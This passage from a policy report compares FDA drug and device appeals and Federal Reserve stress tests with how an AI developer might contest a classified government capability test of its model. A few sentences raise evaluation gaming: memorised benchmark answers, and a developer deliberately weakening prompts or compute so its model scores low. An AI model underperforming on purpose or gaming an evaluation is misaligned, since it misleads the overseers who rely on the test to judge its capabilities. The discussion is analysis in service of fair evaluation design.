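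The second model is one task short, since 27 passes out of 44 would be 61%. Whether it is covered depends on how the office treats the six tasks with faulty scorers. The model isn't covered if the office leaves those tasks out, or if it counts them as failures, which lowers the score to 26 of 50, or 52%. If the office repairs the scorers and reruns the six tasks, the model will be covered if it passes at least four. A developer could therefore prove that the scorers were faulty and still not get the remedy it wants.

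An audit that covers only the passes or only the failures will tend to move the score in one direction. Larkfield, the second model's developer, would naturally examine the 32 passes and ignore the 18 failures. If someone also checked the failures and found two impossible tasks, the score would become 26 of 42, or 62%, and the model would be covered again.

### What a challenger would have to see

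No one can tell from a total score of 56% that ten tasks are impossible. Results for each task would help, especially if they covered several models, because a task that every model fails is suspicious. The office could release these results with the tasks identified only by number, which would reveal little about their content. The results still wouldn't prove that a task is impossible, because a task that every model fails may simply be hard.

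A challenger would need the instructions and the scoring code to prove the fault, and preferably a correct answer that the scorer had rejected. Checking that the official answer passes isn't enough, because the tests that required a function called "get_annotation" accepted the original programmer's fix, and the fault appeared only when someone solved the task another way. The developer of the first model could probably supply such an answer, but it would have no reason to, because its model would be covered once the fault was corrected.

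Faulty scorers are harder to detect from a list of results, because a wrong answer that the scorer accepts looks like any other pass. Several passes by the second model on tasks that stronger models had failed might raise suspicion. Otherwise, Larkfield would need the transcripts of the successful attempts so that its engineers could compare what the model had done with what the scoring code checked.

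If the office tested the model through Larkfield's own servers and wanted to protect its tasks, it would probably make the company delete those transcripts, just as ARC Prize requires developers to keep no data. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing replays of the models' games. If the office ran the model on its own computers and reported only the total, Larkfield would have no record of the attempts and would not even know which 32 tasks its model had passed.

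## How a drug sponsor can answer the regulator

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to let a drug company, known as the sponsor, sell a drug, the sponsor is much better able to challenge the decision than an AI developer that knows only its model's total score. The sponsor ran the trials itself and has all the data. It can read the legal standard that the FDA must apply, and the FDA has to tell it in writing what was wrong with the application.

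Gepirone, an antidepressant, shows how much a sponsor can do with this information. The FDA refused to approve it three times between 2002 and 2007, reversed its view of the evidence in 2016 after an internal appeal, and approved the drug in 2023. Most of the details below come from the FDA's *Center Director Decisional Memo* and the letters and minutes released with it.

### What the sponsor has to prove

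Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a sponsor needs the FDA's approval before it sells a new drug, or an old drug for a new purpose. The sponsor must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The Act defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect the sponsor claims. The FDA usually takes this to mean at least two such trials, each convincing on its own.

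In a typical antidepressant trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, and compare how far each group's depression scores fall. The sponsor chooses the main measure, called the primary endpoint, before it sees any results. The trial usually counts as a success if the drug group does better on that measure and the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 means that if the drug had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. Half of those chance differences would favour the placebo, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a false success in each trial.

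The sponsor sends the FDA its data as well as its conclusions, and the agency's statisticians do their own analysis. In 2017 the FDA told gepirone's sponsor, Fabre-Kramer, that if it resubmitted certain analyses, it should include the complete computer programs and enough documentation for FDA staff to run them. Both sides therefore have the same patient data, though they may still disagree about what it means.

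Sponsors also know the questions in advance, which does much less harm in a drug trial than in a test of an AI model. A model can memorise the answers to a benchmark, whereas knowing which depression scale will be used doesn't change how well gepirone works. But a sponsor could keep running trials until two succeed by luck, and the FDA's reviewers worried that this had happened with gepirone.

### Meetings, agreements and outside experts

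Sponsors can meet FDA staff before and during their trials, and again before they apply. They send written questions, the staff prepare written answers, and the FDA issues minutes afterwards. A sponsor learns what the agency currently thinks, but the agency can change its mind. At a meeting in January 2017, Fabre-Kramer had 16 questions, mostly about whether the reviewers agreed with its plans. The reviewers disagreed on several points. For example, Fabre-Kramer wanted to skip a study of gepirone's effect on the heart's electrical rhythm, and said that the FDA had twice accepted this before 2007. The FDA now insisted on the study because the existing heart data were of poor quality and lacked appropriate controls.

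For some trials, a sponsor can get a firmer commitment through a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the planned design and, if satisfied, agrees to it in writing. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, and the FDA can abandon it if a serious scientific problem emerges after the trial starts. But it strengthens the sponsor's position if a reviewer later objects that the trial measured the wrong thing. Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, would have a similar commitment if the government office had agreed before the test that ten attempts with a fixed computing budget were a fair measure of its model.

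The FDA can also take a difficult case to an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss it in public and vote on specific questions. The agency publishes briefing papers for these meetings. The papers for the gepirone committee (FDA, 2015) included internal statistical and clinical reviews, minutes of meetings with the sponsor and letters from the appeal, so anyone could compare the case against the drug with the sponsor's answer. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

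### Four ways to answer a refusal

If the FDA can't approve an application, it sends a complete response letter that explains the defects and suggests how to fix them. For gepirone (brand name Exxua), the FDA sent "not approvable" letters, the older name for much the same thing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Decadeslong regulatory odyssey ends with FDA nod for Fabre-Kramer's depression med Exxua*.

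The sponsor can withdraw the application or try one of these routes:

| Route | What the sponsor must do | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | Fix the defects, if necessary with new trials or analyses | The FDA's reviewers | New trials can take years |
| Formal dispute resolution | Show that the reviewers misjudged the existing evidence | The next manager up | The sponsor can't add new data or analyses |
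| Hearing | Show a genuine dispute about a fact that could change the outcome | The FDA | The FDA can refuse to hold one |
| Court | Show that the FDA's decision was unreasonable or badly explained | A federal appeals court | A win may only send the case back to the FDA |

FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), reissued in 2019, explains how internal appeals work. A sponsor can appeal against a complete response letter, an order to halt a trial or the rejection of a brand name, but not against advice in meeting minutes. The sponsor should first ask the original officials to reconsider. If they refuse, the appeal goes up one level at a time. Pelham reports in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance Clarifying Dispute Resolution Above Divisional Level* that the highest level is the office of the FDA's Commissioner.

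The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days, but it can take longer if the deciding official needs more information or wants to consult a committee. The ban on new evidence is meant to stop sponsors from taking material to the reviewers' superiors that the reviewers themselves have never seen. It can also block a sponsor whose best argument is a new analysis of old data.

A sponsor that goes to court must already have raised its objections with the FDA, unless it had a good reason not to. It therefore needs to know the agency's reasons early enough to answer them.

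### Two successes in thirteen trials

Bristol-Myers Squibb dropped gepirone in 1992 for business reasons. Fabre-Kramer acquired it the next year and later licensed it to Organon. The exact dates of the last resubmission and the approval come from FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1999 | Organon applies for approval. The FDA declines to review the application because it lacks two adequate trials showing that the drug works. |
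| March 2002 | The FDA refuses approval. |
| June 2004 | The FDA refuses again. |
| November 2007 | The FDA refuses a third time, after Fabre-Kramer has taken the drug back. |
| April 2014 | Reviewers consider a new analysis of the old trials and reach the same conclusion. |
| June 2014 | Fabre-Kramer appeals. |
| December 2015 | An advisory committee votes 9–4 that the evidence of effectiveness is insufficient. |
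| March 2016 | John Jenkins, director of the Office of New Drugs, grants the appeal. |
| August 2016 | Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, upholds his decision. |
| 23 December 2022 | Fabre-Kramer resubmits the application. |
| 22 September 2023 | The FDA approves gepirone. |

Extended-release gepirone went through 13 trials, 12 of them short. In two of the short trials, it beat the placebo on a standard depression scale by a statistically significant margin, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.013. Two others followed the same plans but did not reach statistical significance. An earlier owner of the drug had stopped four trials early for business reasons. The thirteenth, a longer trial of whether the drug prevented relapse, was also unsuccessful.

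Both sides accepted the two successful trials, which would normally have been enough, but they disagreed about the other 11. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh a few good trials against many bad ones, and Jenkins could find no FDA policy that did.

Robert Temple, a senior official in the office that had refused the drug, thought the two successes could be luck. If a sponsor runs only two trials of a useless drug, the chance that both succeed is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%. With 13 trials, the chance of at least two false successes is 1 − 0.975¹³ − 13 × 0.025 × 0.975¹², or about 4%. Leaving out the relapse trial and the four that stopped early reduces it to about 2%. Jenkins thought both chances were small, while Temple's office wanted a chance close to 0.0625%. No rule settled which view was right.

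Those percentages show how often a useless drug would do this well, but effective drugs also fail trials. According to an FDA analysis, approved antidepressants fail to beat a placebo in about half of theirs. If gepirone had a 50% chance of success in each trial, it would succeed in two or fewer out of 13 about 1% of the time, but in two or fewer out of eight about 14% of the time. Temple's doubts therefore look strong if every trial counts equally, and much weaker if the trials that stopped early don't count.

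### When the regulator changes the measure

Some of the trials had a third group of patients, who took an approved antidepressant. When gepirone didn't beat the placebo, the FDA used this group to decide whether the trial should count against it. If the approved drug beat the placebo, the FDA called the trial "negative" and counted it against gepirone. If the approved drug did no better than the placebo either, the FDA called the trial "failed" and ignored it.

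In three trials, the approved drug did not beat the placebo on the planned measure, so under this convention the FDA should have ignored them. Temple's office instead used a different depression scale. On that scale, the approved drug did significantly better than gepirone in all three, so the office counted the trials as negative.

Fabre-Kramer objected, with good reason, that the office had switched measures after seeing the results. The FDA warns sponsors against doing this, because someone who tries enough measures will eventually find one that gives the answer they want. Temple's office acknowledged "some concern" but argued that gepirone's record was so poor that the comparison was still informative. Woodcock sided with Fabre-Kramer on this point. Fabre-Kramer could make the objection because it knew the planned measure, had the data and had received the office's reasoning in a letter.

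Jenkins and Woodcock also disliked sorting trials into successes and failures, because two trials with nearly identical results can end up in different categories. They preferred a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate. One of Fabre-Kramer's advisers had combined all 12 short trials and got a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant. When he kept only patients who were depressed enough at the start to meet a common entry requirement, the p-value fell to 0.021. That result depends on which patients he kept, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Jenkins used the meta-analyses only to check whether the two successful trials were likely to be flukes.

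Woodcock found substantial evidence that gepirone worked, though perhaps less well than some other antidepressants. She called the decision "a matter of regulatory judgment". A public standard can still leave the hardest question to an official's discretion, but Fabre-Kramer knew what the official was judging and could address it.

### Who was allowed to appeal

On 30 June 2014, the FDA refused to hear Fabre-Kramer's appeal because it included an analysis that the reviewers had not considered when they turned down the drug in 2007. But the same office had since reviewed that analysis and rejected it in April 2014. Fabre-Kramer complained to the FDA's chief counsel, and in January 2015 the agency agreed to hear the appeal, calling the case "highly unusual".

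Jenkins asked the FDA's head of biostatistics to re-examine the data, then consulted the advisory committee. The committee voted 11–2 that Fabre-Kramer had adequately described the drug's safety. It also voted 9–4 that the evidence did not show the drug worked, but Jenkins still granted the appeal.

Temple then appealed to Woodcock under a procedure for disputes among FDA staff. Fabre-Kramer had no reason to argue that its own drug didn't work, and the patients who might take it weren't involved. But the procedure let an official who believed the drug was ineffective take the matter higher before the FDA approved it. It didn't provide for input from the sponsor, however, so Fabre-Kramer had to wait while officials argued.

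Fabre-Kramer still could not sell gepirone after winning its appeal. Jenkins had reviewed the whole application and decided that it also needed the heart study, which wasn't part of the dispute, and the company had manufacturing problems to fix. The company worried that its resubmission would go back to the officials who had refused the drug before, and Jenkins promised that they would not hold the appeal against it. Temple attended the company's meeting with the FDA in January 2017, where the reviewers said they would accept Jenkins' conclusion.

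### Vanda's fight for a hearing

Vanda Pharmaceuticals tried every route except running new trials. In 2018 it applied to sell tasimelteon as a treatment for jet lag. The FDA had already approved the drug for a rare sleep disorder. In its main trials, Vanda recorded people's brain activity to measure how well they slept, and asked them to rate how sleepy or alert they felt.

The FDA sent Vanda a complete response letter in 2019. It later explained that jet lag includes poor functioning the next day as well as bad sleep, and that Vanda's rating scales measured only sleepiness. Vanda lost two internal appeals. In 2022 it asked for a hearing, and it eventually submitted statements from five experts in support. In February 2024 the FDA refused both the hearing and the application.

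Vanda argued before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the Act entitles every refused applicant to a hearing. The court rejected that argument on 15 August 2025 in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Garcia, 2025). Judge Garcia, writing for the court, relied on a 1973 Supreme Court decision that allowed the FDA to skip a hearing about withdrawing a drug when no important fact is genuinely in dispute. The same rule applies to new applications.

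But Garcia found a genuine dispute, so the FDA had acted arbitrarily by refusing a hearing. Vanda's experts had explained the link between sleepiness and poor functioning and cited studies to support it, but the FDA had claimed that Vanda merely assumed the link. The FDA had dismissed two studies partly because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese. It had also claimed, without evidence, that people might not realise that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert", even on a numbered scale.

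The FDA had a better argument about statistics. Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyse some of its secondary measures, which makes false positives more likely. One of Vanda's experts analysed the three main trials together and concluded that the risk was negligible, and the FDA's decision did not properly answer him. The court didn't rule that he was right, but the FDA has to hear the evidence when qualified experts give detailed and conflicting reasons, unless it can point to a flaw that settles the matter.

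Garcia also upheld the FDA on two points that limit what a sponsor can challenge. The FDA could define jet lag to include poor functioning the next day, because it had taken the definition from an internationally recognised manual of sleep disorders and explained its choice. But the court required it to address the evidence that Vanda had met that standard. The FDA could also refuse to consider approving the drug only for insomnia caused by jet lag, because Vanda hadn't proposed this until after the complete response letter.

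Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA’s Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) suggests that the ruling could lead to a great many challenges, because the FDA has routinely denied hearings. Vanda claimed that the agency had refused every request for a hearing on a new drug for at least a decade, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Court Overturns FDA Decision to Reject Vanda Pharmaceutical Jet Lag Disorder Treatment*. If so, sponsors could request a hearing but had little chance of getting one.

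After the ruling, the FDA again refused to approve Vanda's drug in January 2026, then granted a hearing (Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Grants Vanda Drug Approval Hearing for Sleep Drug*). Vanda's chief executive called it the first such hearing in over 40 years (American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal*).

### What outsiders can see and do

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes a package of its reviews, letters and memos. Gepirone's package contains enough detail for a reader to repeat the 4% calculation and decide whether Temple or Woodcock had the better argument. A doctor can therefore learn that an approved drug had a weak record in trials.

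Outsiders see much less when the FDA refuses a drug, and sponsors can describe the refusal in their own words. In a 2015 analysis, FDA researchers found that sponsors' public announcements omitted 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, sponsors did not mention it about 40% of the time. These omissions are a reason to be careful with any company's account of a confidential government review, including Anthropic's summary of what CAISI found about Fable 5's safeguards.

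In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 and called this "radical transparency". *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all the letters concerned products the FDA had later approved. Most were already public in the approval packages, as *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) also pointed out. The release still made the letters easier to find and compare, which could help sponsors avoid each other's mistakes.

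Letters about drugs still under review would tell the public more. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025) reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary promised to publish letters as the agency issues them. Investors and patients could then check a sponsor's account immediately instead of waiting for an approval that might never come.

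Anyone can also file a citizen petition, which formally asks the FDA to take an action or not to take one. For example, a group of doctors could ask it to add a warning to a drug's label. The FDA must respond, but it can deny the petition.

Outsiders generally can't use the internal appeals. In its guide, the FDA says that people other than the sponsor are very unlikely to have the information needed to support an appeal. That is probably true, but partly because of the FDA's own confidentiality rules. A patient group that believes the agency wrongly approved a drug can't appeal as Temple did.

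### What stays secret, and from whom

The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the documents it publishes. In the minutes of the January 2017 meeting, it blacked out the names of factories and the level at which Fabre-Kramer had to identify impurities in the pills. It also withheld dozens of pages of draft labelling from the approval package. Critics think the agency hides too much, and Worst Pills, Best Pills News argues that it could revise its rules to treat less information as confidential.

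Most of this secrecy protects the sponsor from its rivals. Fabre-Kramer already knew how it made its pills, but a competitor that learned the process could copy it. Under the classified scheme for AI models, the developer itself may be unable to see the tasks, the threshold or the reasons. A government office could follow the FDA's approach by keeping Larkfield's model design from other companies while giving Larkfield its own results.

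The FDA's process isn't always clear to sponsors either. Makary said that drug developers had long been "playing a guessing game" with the agency. Fabre-Kramer did not know how many unsuccessful trials would be too many, because the FDA had never decided. But the company knew the FDA was counting them, and it could show that the agency had approved another antidepressant with four successful trials and four negative ones.

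### Slow, expensive and mandatory

Both disputes took far longer than an AI developer could wait. The FDA approved gepirone almost 24 years after the first application. Fabre-Kramer spent seven months getting its appeal accepted, and Jenkins then took more than 13 months to decide it, although the agency aims to answer such appeals in 30 days. In 2024 another court ordered the FDA to decide Vanda's jet lag application or hold a hearing, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing*. By then the application had been pending for almost 2,000 days, though the Act gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the chance of a hearing.

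The sponsors were responsible for some of the delay. After Woodcock's decision, Fabre-Kramer still had a heart study and manufacturing work to complete, and it took more than six years to resubmit. The company had also taken more than three years to ask the FDA to reconsider the 2007 refusal.

These disputes also cost a lot of money. FDA Law Blog's *Vanda-Lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (2024) lists separate lawsuits by Vanda over the timing of the jet lag hearing and over access to FDA records. Vanda had another product to sell during its disputes. A small company with a single drug might run out of money before it reached a court, even with a good case.

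A drug also can't be sold until the FDA approves it, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA no such power over AI models. The sponsor has to prove its case and bears the cost of waiting. Patients may go without a useful treatment in the meantime, but the delay protects them if the drug doesn't work. Copying the whole system for AI would require a licence for each model, which the order expressly rules out.

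A government could copy parts of the drug review process without requiring a licence. It could give a developer a written standard, meeting minutes, a chance to agree on the test design in advance and a letter explaining the result. Fabre-Kramer and Vanda needed that kind of information long before they could win an appeal. It would be even more useful to a developer facing a 30-day delay. That developer would probably have to persuade the original testers, because there would be little time to go to anyone else.

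## How a device maker can obtain reasons and appeal

Medical device makers can get appeals answered much faster than drug sponsors can. In 2012 Congress added section 517A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a device maker demand the FDA's reasons for a decision and normally gives the agency 45 to 60 days to answer an appeal.

### Three routes to market

A maker's route depends mainly on how risky its device is and whether something similar is already on sale.

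| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | General rules, plus any special requirements for that type of device, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
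| Premarket approval | High risk | The maker's own evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |

A hypothetical company called Tarnbrook makes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. If a rival already sells software for this purpose, Tarnbrook can apply for 510(k) clearance and name the rival's product as its comparison device, or predicate. The two products must have the same intended use, but they can work differently as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions and Tarnbrook's software is as safe and effective as the rival's.

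Tarnbrook can therefore find out a lot about the standard before applying. It can read the public summary of the predicate's application. It can look up the technical standards that the FDA recognises, such as those for developing medical software, and state that its product meets them. The FDA also publishes guidance on the tests it expects for many types of device.

If Tarnbrook's software were the first of its kind, it would have no predicate, and Tarnbrook could request De Novo classification. The FDA would set and publish requirements for this type of device, and later makers could name Tarnbrook's software as their predicate. A high-risk device, such as a new heart valve, usually needs clinical trials and premarket approval. The FDA sometimes consults a panel of outside experts before deciding on these applications. It approved 70% of the applications it sent to panels in the five years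 before it changed the panel meetings in 2010, and 92% afterwards, according to lawyers whose analysis MedTech Dive reported.

A 510(k) standard is relative, like the reported definition of a covered frontier model, but Tarnbrook chooses the comparison device (the predicate) and knows roughly how well it performed. The standard can still be low, because if the predicate misses many bleeds, a new product that misses just as many may be substantially equivalent to it.

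### The right to a written explanation

Section 517A (U.S. Code, *Agency documentation and review of significant decisions regarding devices*) requires the FDA to write a "substantive summary" of the scientific and regulatory reasons for each significant decision by its device centre. The FDA must give the summary to the applicant on request.

FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2020), a set of questions and answers on the law, explains that this may be the lead reviewer's final memo or another document that covers:

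- the reasons for the decision;
- how the FDA kept its demands on the maker to the minimum necessary;
- any serious disagreement that affected the decision, and how the staff resolved it;
- the published research and technical standards that the decision-maker relied on.

The third item is especially useful to a company planning an appeal. If one reviewer thought Tarnbrook's test was large enough and another didn't, Tarnbrook can find out that FDA staff disagreed and how the disagreement was resolved. In the hypothetical Larkfield case, the government office's memo on the doubtful third attempt would contain the same kind of information, but no law entitles Larkfield to read it.

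The FDA's list of significant decisions includes clearances and approvals as well as refusals. It also includes some decisions that come before a trial starts, such as a refusal to let a maker test a device on patients or a failure to agree on a trial's protocol. A device maker can therefore challenge the design of a trial before paying to run it.

A De Novo applicant probably has a right to the FDA's reasons now, but it might have to argue for it. The FDA's 2020 guide treated De Novo decisions as outside section 517A. In December 2022, Congress amended the section to include "a petition for classification" under the part of the Act that contains the De Novo route, but the sentence on who can obtain a summary of the reasons still mentions only a "report or application". The FDA warns that its guides may be out of date, and its regulation, *Requests for supervisory review of certain decisions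 made by the Center*, still had the older list in February 2026.

### Thirty days to appeal

A company appeals to the supervisor of the official who made the decision, or to someone higher. The FDA must receive the appeal within 30 days of the decision. According to FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2022), the law doesn't provide for extensions, and a company can't meet the deadline by sending a partial appeal.

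If the FDA refused to clear Tarnbrook's software on 1 March and Tarnbrook used all the time it had, the latest dates would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The FDA receives the appeal, with a request for a meeting. |
| 30 April | Tarnbrook meets the supervisor. |
| 30 May | The supervisor decides. |

Without a meeting, the decision would be due on 15 May. If the supervisor consults experts outside the FDA, none of the agency's deadlines apply. The appeal doesn't suspend the original decision, so Tarnbrook can't sell the software while it waits.

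If Tarnbrook loses, it can appeal again within the device centre under the same deadlines. The head of a division usually signs a refusal of 510(k) clearance, and the centre has three levels above that. If both sides took all the time allowed at every level, these appeals would take 270 days, after which Tarnbrook could go to the FDA Commissioner's office. A company that appealed immediately each time and never asked for a meeting would need at most 135 days, though running a new test might be quicker.

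The law sets no deadline for the FDA to provide its summary of reasons. If the FDA took five weeks, Tarnbrook would receive the summary after its deadline to appeal. Tarnbrook should request the summary on the day of the refusal and start writing its appeal based on the refusal letter.

A device maker has 60 days to appeal a lesser decision, such as a request for more information, and the FDA can extend this limit for a good reason, such as a government shutdown. The FDA has no legal deadline for answering these appeals, but it says it tries to meet the deadlines for appeals of major decisions.

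### What Tarnbrook could argue

Suppose Tarnbrook tested its software on 200 scans that a group of radiologists had labelled as showing bleeding. The software flagged 176 of them, or 88%. The predicate had flagged 92% in its own test, and the FDA concluded that Tarnbrook's software was less effective.

Tarnbrook then re-examines the 24 scans its software missed and decides that 10 of them show no bleeding. If the company is right, the software found 176 of 190 bleeds, or 93%, and did about as well as the predicate.

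The supervisor's options depend on when Tarnbrook made that discovery. If Tarnbrook told the reviewers about the 10 scans before they decided, the supervisor can consider whether they were wrong to ignore the point. If Tarnbrook found the mistake afterwards, the new labels are new data. The supervisor would normally send the matter back to the original reviewers, as with a drug, but may consider the evidence if that would speed things up. Either way, a careful supervisor would ask whether Tarnbrook had also rechecked the 176 scans that its software flagged.

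Tarnbrook could probably make a simpler argument on appeal without new data, because the FDA allows graphs, simple analyses and other minor clarifications. With 200 scans, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4.5 percentage points, so the software's true rate could be from about 83.5% to 92.5%. That range includes the predicate's score but also much worse performance, so the supervisor might reasonably decide that Tarnbrook needs a larger test.

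Tarnbrook makes its case directly to the supervisor at the meeting. Members of the original review team may attend, but the supervisor is supposed to stop them from interfering. Tarnbrook can also complain to the device centre's ombudsman, who mediates disputes and investigates claims that staff were biased or retaliated against a company for appealing. An AI developer that expects to submit its next model to the same agency might value the ombudsman's protection as much as the appeal.

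### Appeals against a clearance

Under Section 517A, "any person" may request a review of decisions that include clearances and approvals. On that wording, a rival or a patients' group could ask a supervisor to reconsider the clearance of a device they think is dangerous. Neither the internal appeals process for drug companies nor the published text of Executive Order 14409 gives outsiders a similar option.

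The right is hard for outsiders to use. The FDA gives its summary of reasons only to the applicant, so everyone else has to file a freedom of information request and will get a redacted copy. The 30-day limit still applies, so an outsider may have to appeal before receiving anything. If Tarnbrook's software missed bleeds in children, a hospital might not discover this until months after the deadline. It could then file a citizen petition, which has no such limit.

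Tarnbrook's right to the summary would help the outsider in one way. Agencies can often withhold documents that reveal their internal deliberations, but the FDA accepts that it can't withhold a section 517A summary on that ground. Anyone who requested the summary and was willing to wait could therefore see the disagreements among the FDA's reviewers.

### The outside panel

Supervisors may be reluctant to overrule their own staff. A maker denied premarket approval can petition the Commissioner within 30 days for a review that includes outside experts, and it can treat a "not approvable" letter as a denial for this purpose. Any interested person can also petition against an approval.

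The law bars the ordinary device panels from hearing these petitions, so the FDA uses a separate Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel. Its three standing voting members, including the chair, have broad scientific expertise. The FDA adds at least three temporary voting members who know the subject, and it excludes anyone who was substantially involved in the case. Two other members represent consumers and industry but don't vote.

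This panel hears a dispute over a decision the device centre has already made, whereas an ordinary panel advises the FDA before a decision. The centre defends its decision and the maker argues against it. Panel members question both sides, but the sides may not question or debate each other. Within 15 days the chair sends a recommendation and any minority views to the director of the centre or the Commissioner, who makes the final decision.

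Makers can also ask for the panel in other scientific disputes, although the FDA can refuse. They normally have to go through the lower levels of appeal first. The panel doesn't hear claims of bias or arguments about the FDA's legal authority.

It looks like a good model for a dispute over an AI test, but makers have hardly used it. The FDA describes the petitions as long, expensive and sometimes adversarial, and says makers have rarely used them. In 2003 the device centre's ombudsman granted the only request for the panel, but the centre then postponed the meeting indefinitely. An annual report by the ombudsman shows no requests in 2004 or 2005.

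### How often do appeals succeed?

The figures are old but fairly encouraging for device makers. The Gray Sheet's *510(k) Appeals Record Bodes Well For Future Of Dispute Resolution* reports that an FDA staff member told an industry workshop that appellants had won over 40% of 510(k)-related appeals since January 1993. In its later article *Pro-Industry Dispute Decisions Continue To Outnumber CDRH-Favored Results*, the ombudsman Les Weinstein said that decisions in disputes were twice as likely to favour industry as to favour the FDA. If every decision favoured one side or the other, industry won about two-thirds of them.

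The supervisors evidently did not automatically approve their staff's decisions. But the two figures don't mean that 40% or more of the FDA's refusals were wrong, because companies presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. The figures probably cover different kinds of dispute, and both seem to predate section 517A.

In 2019 the FDA told the White House budget office that the number of appeals had been falling since 2012. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2025) reports an increase over the last few years and adds 40 appeals a year to the agency's earlier estimate. The agency assumes each appeal takes about eight hours of paperwork. That sounds low for a company that hires lawyers, but an appeal with a summary of four to six pages is still much cheaper than a lawsuit.

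### Hiding the test from the developers

Contamination can also inflate the scores of AI medical software. In 2025 the FDA's device centre issued draft guidance on what makers should include in applications for AI-enabled devices, according to MedTech Dive.

Tarnbrook can deal with contamination by keeping the test scans away from its developers. It could collect scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data and give them to a separate team, which would test the finished software and tell the developers only the overall result. The FDA would see the detailed results and the protocol, including where the scans came from, who labelled them and what counts as a correct answer.

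Within the company, the test is then secret only from the people who could tune the software to it. If the FDA refused clearance, the separate team could open the 24 missed scans and look for wrong labels. Tarnbrook might have to retire those scans as a hidden test once its developers had seen them, but it would know whether the score was right. Larkfield could check its hacking score similarly if the government office let a few Larkfield employees with security clearances see the tasks and forbade them to discuss the tasks with the engineers who train the model.

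A company that holds its own test can also improve its chance of passing by running the test repeatedly. Suppose the software needs to find 180 of 200 bleeds to pass, and its true success rate is 88%, slightly too low. It has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If Tarnbrook made five versions with this success rate and tried each on 200 fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be over 70%. The FDA therefore needs to know how many times Tarnbrook ran the test as well as the final score.

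Larkfield, by contrast, would be tempted to make its model score low, because a high score delays the model's release. It might use weak prompts or too little computing power and report that the model had failed. Device regulators can rely largely on the maker's own tests because the maker has to prove that its product works. A government that wants to find dangerous abilities has a stronger reason to run the test itself.

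### What the public summaries contain

After the FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, the public can usually read a summary written by the applicant. The summary names the predicate device, describes the new device and its intended use, compares the two and outlines the tests. For De Novo and premarket approval decisions, the FDA publishes longer summaries of the evidence.

A radiologist could use Tarnbrook's summary to check whether the predicate does the same job. If the summary gives the number of scans and the success rate, the radiologist can also calculate the margin of error. But finding a wrong label requires the scans themselves.

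An overall success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 80% of the bleeds in Tarnbrook's test came from one make of scanner and the rest came from an older make. If the software found 95% of the bleeds on the first and 70% on the second, its overall rate would be 90%. A hospital that owned only the older scanners would miss three bleeds in ten if it relied on the software. If the summary didn't separate the results by scanner, the hospital could test the software on its own past scans, since it already knows which of those patients had bleeding.

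## Bank stress tests, where the regulator kept its models private

A device maker usually runs its own test and sends the FDA the results. Large American banks are more like an AI developer facing the classified test, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests them itself and for years kept most of the details of its scoring private. The result helps determine how much capital a bank must have, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

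### An invented recession

The first test took place in 2009, during the financial crisis, when investors had stopped believing what banks said about their losses. Regulators tested 19 large institutions, published the results and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that nine raised the money privately within six months. Michael Barr worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later ran bank supervision at the Fed. Congress made the tests a legal requirement in 2010.

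Each year the Fed designs a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed uses its own models to project how much each bank would make or lose over nine quarters. It relies on detailed data from the banks but generally not on the banks' own estimates.

The system consists of 21 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). For most types of loan, the projected loss in each quarter is:

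probability of default × share of the loan lost after a default × amount owed at default

If 2% of a bank's $10 billion of car loans default in a quarter and the bank loses 40% of the money on those, the projected loss is $80 million. Other models project the bank's income, running costs and trading losses. The Fed assumes that the bank keeps lending throughout, so a bank can't do well in the test by planning to shrink.

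### From a projection to a binding number

The main measure is a bank's common equity tier 1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Since 2020 the Fed has used the projected fall in this ratio to set each bank's stress capital buffer. The buffer is 2.5% or the following sum, whichever is greater:

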